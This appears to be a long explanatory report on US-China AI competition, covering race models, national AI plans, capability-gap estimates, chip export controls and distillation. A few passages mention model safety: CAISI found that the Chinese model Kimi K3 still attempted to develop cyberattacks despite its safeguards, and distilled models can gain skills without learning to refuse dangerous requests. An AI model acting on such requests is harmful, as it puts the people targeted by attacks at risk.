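*To regulate or not* (2019), by The Anh Han and colleagues, sets out a model that includes another commercial reason to be careful. Developers choose between safe and unsafe work in each of many rounds. Unsafe work is faster, but the developer may suffer a disaster that destroys its gains. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a further penalty in this model, in which nobody adopts a developer's product if others discover that it ignored safety. Such penalties encourage sellers to avoid faults that buyers can detect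 and that hurt the seller, but sellers have much weaker reasons to prevent a disaster that harms everyone.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that when a technology becomes safer, states may respond by deploying riskier versions of it, which can cancel the improvement. They also find that in a very hostile race, a capable follower may gamble on an unsafe system, so the risk falls if it catches up. In the 2013 model, by contrast, narrowing the gap never reduces the risk.

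### States as single teams

The companies that build frontier models also compete within each country, so neither state is a single team. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories with no foreign rival. In the model, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts. If they followed a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69.

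Gan took the 18 months from a scenario as an input, and only the 69 is a result. Still, the comparison suggests that an agreement between the two governments would not end the race unless each also restrained its own companies. The White House accord of September 2026, which six American companies signed, includes safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so it doesn't slow the companies in Gan's model.

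Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise find that splitting an industry among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. When the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. This gives governments an argument for merging laboratories, but a single national project might look more threatening to the other country and so increase enmity.

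### People playing the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a game in pairs. In each round, a player who chose "Safe" moved forward one step, while a player who chose "Unsafe" moved 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

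The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so (p = 0.002). The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, was weaker, and just reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Only the player who had taken the risk suffered the setback, so the experiment provides little evidence about fear of a shared disaster.

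Simulation games resemble real politics more closely than the game-theory model does. In Intelligence Rising, four teams play two governments and two technology companies. Every turn, each team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort, and it can keep either decision secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players.

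Teams playing companies usually ended up racing each other. They stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, contrary to the assumption of a single winner. When one bloc did fall behind, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Players sometimes agreed to slow down and work on safety, but usually only after governments had stepped in, and deception was common. Good outcomes almost always required coordination.

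These are the impressions of three facilitators, who had also designed the game, judged the players' moves and helped write the paper. Facilitators filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games, and the paper doesn't report how often each outcome occurred. The rules also start the players in something like a race, so the games can't show that governments would begin one.

Another problem is that most players came through networks interested in AI risk. Of the 35 games that were not fully remote, 21 took place in Britain, 7 in the United States and none in China, so the moves of "Beijing" probably reflect how Western players imagine the Chinese government. The games are useful for finding ways an agreement could fail, such as a secret project or a stolen model. Learning whether real governments cut safety because of a rival would require records of their decisions, such as one showing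 that officials shortened a test after news of a foreign model.

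## The American and Chinese national AI plans compared

The main American document is *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration released in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". China has two counterparts. In August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, launched "AI Plus", an initiative to spread AI through the economy. In March 2026 the national legislature adopted a five-year plan that also covers AI.

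### The American plan

Three of President Trump's advisers signed the introduction to the Action Plan. They compare the AI race to the space race and write that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". They also expect the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set the world's standards, a claim the administration repeated in its 2026 statement on super intelligence.

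*America's AI Action Plan* contains 90 actions for federal agencies, according to AI Law Wiki. The White House wants agencies to repeal rules that slow AI development, exempt data centres from much of the usual environmental review and offer federal land for building them. It also wants American companies to sell complete packages of chips, models and applications to friendly countries, and tighter controls to keep the best hardware from rivals. The plan has no overall budget and relies on private investment and existing programmes. The White House also wants agencies to consider withholding some AI funding from states with burdensome AI laws.

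Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan, on data-centre permits, AI exports and ideological bias in the models that agencies buy. In November 2025 he started the Genesis Mission by another order, an Energy Department programme to speed up science with AI, and in December he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The renaming order and the accord with six companies followed in September 2026.

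The White House says that companies must be free of "red tape" so that the United States can keep its global leadership. This roughly fits the game-theory model's prediction that a competitor will loosen precautions to stay ahead. But this is only the administration's stated reason, and an administration that dislikes regulation might have cut the rules even without a rival.

The same plan adds precautions, mostly for national security. It orders tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it funds research into why models behave as they do. Research institutions with federal money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers. But the White House also wants to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidelines on AI risk.

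The American plan treats China as an opponent. American diplomats are to "counter Chinese influence" in bodies such as the United Nations and the International Telecommunication Union. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, is to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. The White House wants other countries to adopt DNA screening, but plans to work on this with "allies and partners". The plan contains no proposal to negotiate common standards with China, and the White House expects to set the standards by winning the AI race.

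### AI Plus and the five-year plan

AI Plus, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), covers science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and global cooperation, including specific topics such as crop breeding, care for the elderly and government paperwork. Its targets are a "penetration rate" for new smart devices and AI agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and a fully "smart" society in China by 2035.

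The State Council doesn't define the penetration rate, so it would be hard to show that China had missed the target. The rate could refer to people, companies or products. The devices include phones and cars, so ordinary replacement of old phones might account for much of the increase.

The policy instruments are more specific. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, coordinates the work, and every province and ministry has to carry it out. The State Council promises public purchasing, long-term state investment, shared computing centres and more tolerance for failed experiments. It also encourages universities to give students credit for contributing to open-source projects. A later policy on factories, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (translated by CSET), calls for selecting 1,000 model enterprises. Like the White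 House, the State Council gives no total spending figure.

The State Council lists opaque models, false answers and biased algorithms as safety risks. It calls for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and it wants AI policy to soften the effect on jobs. It doesn't discuss terrorists using AI to make weapons, though a policy on adoption wouldn't necessarily cover that. It names no rival, calls AI an "international public good" and wants the United Nations to be the main channel for global rules. Its call for breakthroughs in AI chips is probably in part a response to American restrictions, which it doesn't mention.

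The five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, is more openly competitive. DigiChina notes in *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that it is the first since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips. The plan promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). In the same piece, the researcher Meicen Sun recalls that five years earlier Chinese policymakers mainly wanted to avoid falling too far behind the United States. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that on the military side the plan emphasises AI, autonomous systems and "intelligentised" warfare.

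| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | "Global dominance" in AI | AI in use throughout the economy and society; leadership in AI and other technologies |
| Main instruments | Fewer rules, faster permits, exports to allies, export controls | Adoption targets, state investment and purchasing, shared computing, open-source software |
| Money | No total; mostly private | No total; state funds alongside private companies |
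| Safety | Tests for cyber and weapons risks; research on controlling models | Security reviews, monitoring for faults, emergency response |
| The rival | An influence to counter and a target of export controls | Not mentioned in AI Plus |

### One race or two

Commentators often read these documents to mean that Washington wants the most capable models while Beijing wants AI in wide use. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, writes that the United States runs sprints and China a marathon. On this view, the Trump administration believes, as Beijing does not, that whoever first builds AI far beyond human ability will gain a decisive advantage. The German broadcaster DW likewise contrasts the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies spend on the frontier with China's cheaper, "good enough" open models.

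The adoption targets and the American language of winning both support this reading. But the White House also writes that the bottleneck for AI is often slow adoption rather than a lack of good models. It calls for a "try-first" culture in industry and for access to frontier models for every federal employee who could benefit from them. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are to keep comparing the United States' adoption of AI tools with that of its competitors and its adversaries' security services.

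China is also pursuing frontier AI. The State Council wants research on new model designs and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. The draft five-year plan includes a promise to explore paths to artificial general intelligence, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). The American Action Plan never mentions artificial general intelligence, although the United States is said to be obsessed with it. Chinese developers produced 30 of the notable models in Stanford's latest AI Index, compared with 50 from the United States, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026).

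It is also hard to tell whether Beijing's approach reflects its preferences or its shortage of advanced chips. A country short of chips will look for efficient models and applications that need little computing power, whether or not it wants to build the biggest model in the world. If Chinese companies had as many chips as their American competitors and still trained smaller models, the case that the two countries are running different races would be much stronger.

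The two governments therefore seem to be in the same contest but to emphasize different things. Even if Rapley is right about the marathon, that wouldn't lead them to an agreement. Rapley expects that if America's most advanced systems frighten Washington, Beijing will tell it to restrain them while China continues its own AI work.

### How far apart the best models are

Estimates of the American lead in 2026 range from nothing to about nine months. Much of the variation comes from the method.

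Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests into one scale, which the research group uses to measure how long Chinese models took to reach a level that American models had already reached. Epoch AI found that the lag since 2023 has averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14. In a separate comparison from May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. The strongest open-weight models have lately been Chinese, so this second lag is a guide to the gap between the countries, but only a rough one.

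CAISI uses a method from school testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and converts abilities into points. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave that model 800 points and gave 1,260 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

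DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months. The difference lies largely in the tests, as some of CAISI's scores show:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (school mathematics, public) | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science, public) | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software, public) | 74% | 81% |
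| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, not public) | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (translating programs, not public) | 44% | 78% |

Developers can prepare a model for public tests, either deliberately or by accidentally including the questions in its training data, and that would explain the pattern. But the mathematics and science tests are also nearly too easy for both models, which leaves little room for a gap and would explain the pattern more simply. The Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis is an average of test scores, so it can also hide a large difference if many of its tests are easy.

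The next strong Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was released in June 2026 and trailed the American models by less. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about equal to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier, in December 2025. In hacking tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On PortBench it scored 42%, still no better than DeepSeek's model. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, scored 57% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Comparisons of publicly available models can therefore understate the American lead.

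CAISI is not neutral. It is part of NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded to an earlier evaluation by saying "American AI dominates". But CAISI chose its tests for DeepSeek before seeing the results, and its estimates are close to Epoch AI's long-run average.

Other estimates give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Stanford's figure was 2.7% in March 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% by October. These figures come from different sources and may use different yardsticks, so the rise from 2.7% to 6% doesn't mean that China fell back in the spring. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?*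 (2026), a study of 447 models, found that the gap ranged from 1.4% to 6.8% depending on the method. It also found that developers' own scores were about five percentage points too high, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies.

A percentage lead is also hard to interpret. On Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, leading models have ratings of around 1,500. A 2.7% lead there would be about 40 points, meaning people would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. That is a small advantage in everyday conversation, but it is weak evidence of how the models compare on tasks that most users never try.

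In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for text on Arena and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The headline was an exaggeration, because Anthropic had released a better model, Fable 5, in June.

The measurements of the American lead in months also predate the autumn's American releases. By late November, people were talking about a widening gap, with Chinese models perhaps falling up to nine months behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, attributes the widening gap to export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The lead is probably four to nine months.

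### Computing capacity

The American lead in computing power is much larger. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing performance of the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China had 15%. The data covered only a minority of the world's capacity, and supercomputers with secretive owners are easy to miss, so the estimate of China's share might be too low.

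China is also more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain, according to research summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

China has a fraction of the United States' computing power, yet its best model is only months behind. Chinese companies may use chips more efficiently, learn from American models, or both. But computing power also determines how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve, which a comparison of the two countries' best models does not measure.

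### The case against calling it a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of talking about a race, of actually racing, and of somebody winning. They argued that the talk alone can do harm, because people who believe they are in a race have less patience for safety work and public debate, and that it may also start a real race. In *There Can Be No Winners in a US-China AI Arms Race* (2025), Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo argued that more chips would no longer give the United States a lasting advantage, and that both countries would do better to work on shared problems.

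Chinese experts interviewed by the state-run Global Times in September 2026 made similar points. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Xin Qiang of Fudan University said that Washington's focus on containing China was crowding out attention to safety and long-term risks. Xin expected a winner-takes-all approach to make common rules harder to write.

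Statements by American politicians gave Xin's argument some support. That weekend, Trump had answered a question about slowing down or regulating AI by saying that whoever wins the AI race "wins". The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that Congress would not lead on AI safety regulation and called losing the edge to China a national security threat. But both also spoke of "guardrails", so the rivalry had not driven safety out of the discussion. Xin also argued that rules on AI should not lock in anyone's existing advantage, a position that serves the interests of a trailing country.

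The usual reply is that the rivalry exists whatever people call it. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, written after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, describes the tension as structural. Both governments want the best commercial models to prevail in their strategic competition, and both fear that those models will create security threats they can't manage. China's promise of "extraordinary measures" supports the reply, since nobody in Washington wrote it.

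Both sides can be right, because the critics mostly object to the idea of a finish line, and those who answer them show only that the two states compete. The dispute depends on whether a lead of a few months could become permanent. So far Chinese companies have kept catching up, which looks like a contest without an end. That could change if AI begins to improve itself quickly, because the leader might then pull away before anyone could copy its work. People who expect this will find the word "race" accurate.

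### Competition for partners in Southeast Asia

Both governments also compete to supply other countries with AI, and Southeast Asia has become a focus, according to CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026). The White House offers its full package to any country "willing to join America's AI alliance". It warns that countries that can't buy American AI will turn to rivals. The State Council promises to help poorer countries develop their own AI, and Chinese companies give many of their models away. Rapley adds that Beijing offers its domestic AI rules as a template to trading partners that adopt Chinese AI.

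Open-weight models appeal to governments that don't want to depend on a foreign company's servers. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Earlier versions used models from Meta and Google. Choosing Chinese hardware can be more delicate. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system running on Huawei chips, and her office soon withdrew the remarks.

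These countries can take parts of each package. They can run a Chinese model on American chips under their own laws, so they have a practical interest in safety tests that both suppliers recognise. For example, when CAISI and its British counterpart tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks. Any country that adopts the model takes on that problem, but an American test result will persuade few people there if they see it as part of a sales campaign.

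## US limits on China's access to chips, rented computing and model outputs

China has far less computing power for AI than the United States, partly because of American export controls, which forbid selling certain goods or technology abroad without a government licence. Since October 2022 the US government has used these controls to keep the best AI chips from Chinese companies. It has since turned its attention to two ways around them: renting the chips in another country's data centre and training a model on an American model's answers.

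### How a chip control works

Most of the rules come from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, rates its H200 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The H200 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast, so its TPP is the same in either format. BIS also divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres to get its "performance density". Without this second measure, a buyer could link many small chips that each stay under the limit.

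Exporting a chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more to China requires a licence. The exporter's application names the buyer and the use, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judges it under a published policy. BIS nearly always refuses under a "presumption of denial", but may approve under "case-by-case review". The government can therefore change what China gets by changing the review policy, without changing the thresholds.

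Since 17 November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiaries anywhere in the world, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Alibaba, for example, can't avoid the requirement by having chips delivered to an office in Singapore.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chip need not enter the United States. BIS regulates it through the "foreign direct product rule", which covers goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. The rule covers nearly all of the most advanced chips, because American companies supply all the software used to design them. In January 2025 BIS extended the rule to more destinations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025).

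### Chips designed to fit under the limit

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, applied only to chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia sold a version of its A100 with a slower connection in China as the A800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed test and added one for performance density, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new limits. The H200 and the H20 came out after the first rule, so their entries for 2022 show how that rule would have treated them.

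| Nvidia chip | TPP | Performance density | Connection (GB/s) | Licence for China under 2022 rule? | Under 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

The 2023 rule also has a second category for weaker chips, which begins at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 falls just short of both thresholds. It calculates slowly for an AI chip but has fast memory, which makes it better at running finished models than at training new ones.

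The Bureau of Industry and Security described the 2022 and 2023 controls as a way to restrict China's ability to buy and make chips "critical for military advantage". In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* summarises the aim as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. The policy seeks a relative gain, in which American companies lose sales but the United States benefits because China falls further behind.

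In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have extended export licensing to the whole world, with easy terms for close allies and limits on quantities for most other countries. It also covered the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but it didn't formally remove it until November 2026. In between, exporters were unsure which older requirements still applied, and on 31 May 2026 BIS had to confirm that the requirement on Chinese subsidiaries was still in force.

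### The H20 and the H200

The administration changed its mind about the H20 twice in 2025. In April it told Nvidia the chip now needed a licence, and in July it promised to grant licences. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales to China. The legal basis was doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Little money was at stake in the end, because Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the following quarter. Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it.

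In December 2025 Trump went further and cleared the H200, whose TPP is more than six times that of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by moving chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips don't.

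The government's share rose to 25% and became an import tariff. Under the new conditions, an independent laboratory must test the chips inside the United States, according to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. Chips going from Taiwan to China therefore enter the United States first, and the government collects the tariff when they do. Exporters must also give BIS a list of any Chinese customers who will use the chips remotely.

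The Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals, three people told The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). But in July 2026 Kessler told Congress that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

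By then the Chinese government was the main obstacle. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries of Nvidia H200 chips under individual import permits. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, James (2026) wrote in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Many went to Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

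On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, but did not explain why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts sales for the quarter ending 25 October at $2.4 billion. It reports that several Chinese companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval.

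These figures are hard to reconcile. Assuming an H200 costs $25,000 to $30,000, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 96,000 chips, which would match ten buyers with about 10,000 each. But 600,000 chips would be worth at least $15 billion, so either Nvidia hadn't recorded most of the stored chips as sales in that quarter or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

### Rented computing and the rule of November 2026

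For years, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could legally rent access to it over a network. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power this way was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The hardware could stay in a country such as Malaysia while only the results went to China.

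On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), to limit this. Under its text, the rule took effect when it was published in the Federal Register on 19 November, though some press reports gave the date as 16 November. It is an "interim final rule", so it applies while the public is still commenting on it. Comments close on 19 January 2027.

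Under the first part, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS sets the threshold for "significant" at a combined TPP of 12 million and reviews applications case by case.

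The threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H200s, which have a TPP of about 15,800 each. A university laboratory renting a few hundred of these chips would be under it. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 Nvidia H800s to train its V3 model in 2024. The H800 has about the same TPP as the H200, so that cluster had a combined TPP of about 32 million, which would be well over the threshold.

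The obvious way around the limit is to spread the work over several sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS therefore counts "linked" data centres together, meaning those that share work and data as a single network. Training a large model usually needs tightly connected chips, so this rule should catch most large-scale training. Running a finished model for customers is easier to divide among unconnected sites, so a Chinese company may still be able to rent a lot of computing for that purpose in small portions.

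A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers after buying the chips. Data centres that were already serving them before publication have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what users see on social media. This clearly benefits ByteDance, which depends on them for TikTok.

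The second part requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". American-owned companies there are exempt if they report monthly to BIS, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one. The White House is trying to sell these same countries a complete American AI package, and the unequal treatment gives them a reason to question how dependable that package would be. BIS also threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

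The rule also makes it harder for chip factories to show that a chip they make for a designer in a restricted country isn't an advanced AI chip. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS makes "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. Data-centre owners who relied on the 2009 opinion may therefore have to defend their past rentals as well as apply for licences.

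### The Megaspeed inquiry

BIS said in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. BIS usually writes the rules it issues. It probably didn't write this one because of a dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Chinese customers computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia.

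US officials suspect Megaspeed of also diverting Nvidia chips to China itself. Renting was legal, but sending the chips to China without a licence would have been a crime. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. American agents and Singapore police inspected the company's premises, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry. By mid-November 2026 the Singapore police had found no offence but were still investigating, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

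*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. That is five times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October, though only some of the chips may have reached China.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of acting too late against Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. If Trump was right, a wish to keep relations calm had weakened a control that the administration presents as a matter of national security. Trump was leaving that day for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi.

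### Minerals and the truce

On 17 November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against what the two sides had agreed.

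China has carried out such threats before. In August 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States the day after Washington announced new chip controls. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it required licences for seven rare earths. Rare earths go into the strong magnets used in cars, missiles and the machines that make chips, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply.

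The sharpest exchange began on 30 September 2025, when BIS published a rule extending its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them. Nine days later China announced controls on more rare earths and claimed authority over foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. This claim closely resembled the American rule on foreign-made goods, although China had spent years denouncing American "long-arm jurisdiction".

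Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) has since extended the American suspension until 10 January 2027. The truce fits the earlier reasoning about relative gains, because each side could do the other serious and roughly comparable damage. But it suspends only particular measures the two governments had aimed at each other's industries, and it contains no rule about AI.

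### Distillation

In distillation, engineers call the model that learns the "student" and the model whose outputs it learns from the "teacher". In the classic version the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the next word in a sentence is "car". Ordinary training only tells the student that "car" is correct. A teacher that gives "car" a probability of 70% and "truck" 25% also shows it that "truck" was a reasonable guess. The student is adjusted to minimise

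loss = −Σ p(teacher) × log p(student)

where the sum runs over all possible next words. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

Outsiders usually get only text from a commercial model, but they can train their own model on its answers and any reasoning it outputs. They can also use it to grade their own model's work. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about doing it with a competitor's model without permission.

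In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused organisations based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

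Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, data about the requests and information from other firms. It didn't publish the records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and favours tighter chip controls. But it gave specific numbers for named companies, which would be risky to invent. The Chinese government rejected the American accusations as groundless. In 2025, DeepSeek had responded to earlier suspicions by saying that it hadn't deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although its training data included web pages that contained some.

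Even if the numbers are right, they don't show how much training on Claude's outputs improved the Chinese models. At an average of 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) each, 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 460 times as many. But the last stage of training needs far less data. In 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to pass on its R1 model's reasoning skills to smaller models. By that standard, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have taught a model a great deal, and DeepSeek's 150,000 much less.

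Distillation also matters for safety because a student model can pick up a teacher model's skills without learning to refuse dangerous requests. This could explain the weak safeguards in some Chinese models, but they would also be weak if a company did little safety training.

### How much the controls have slowed China

The limits most clearly affect how much computing power China has. The United States has more partly because its companies invest more, but China's internet giants would certainly have bought more Nvidia chips if they could.

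Smuggling makes up part of the shortfall. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. These figures are highly uncertain, but the central estimate is larger than the 80,000 to 96,000 chips that Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 would have covered.

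China's own chip production is growing from a low base. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. By August 2026, James said domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market.

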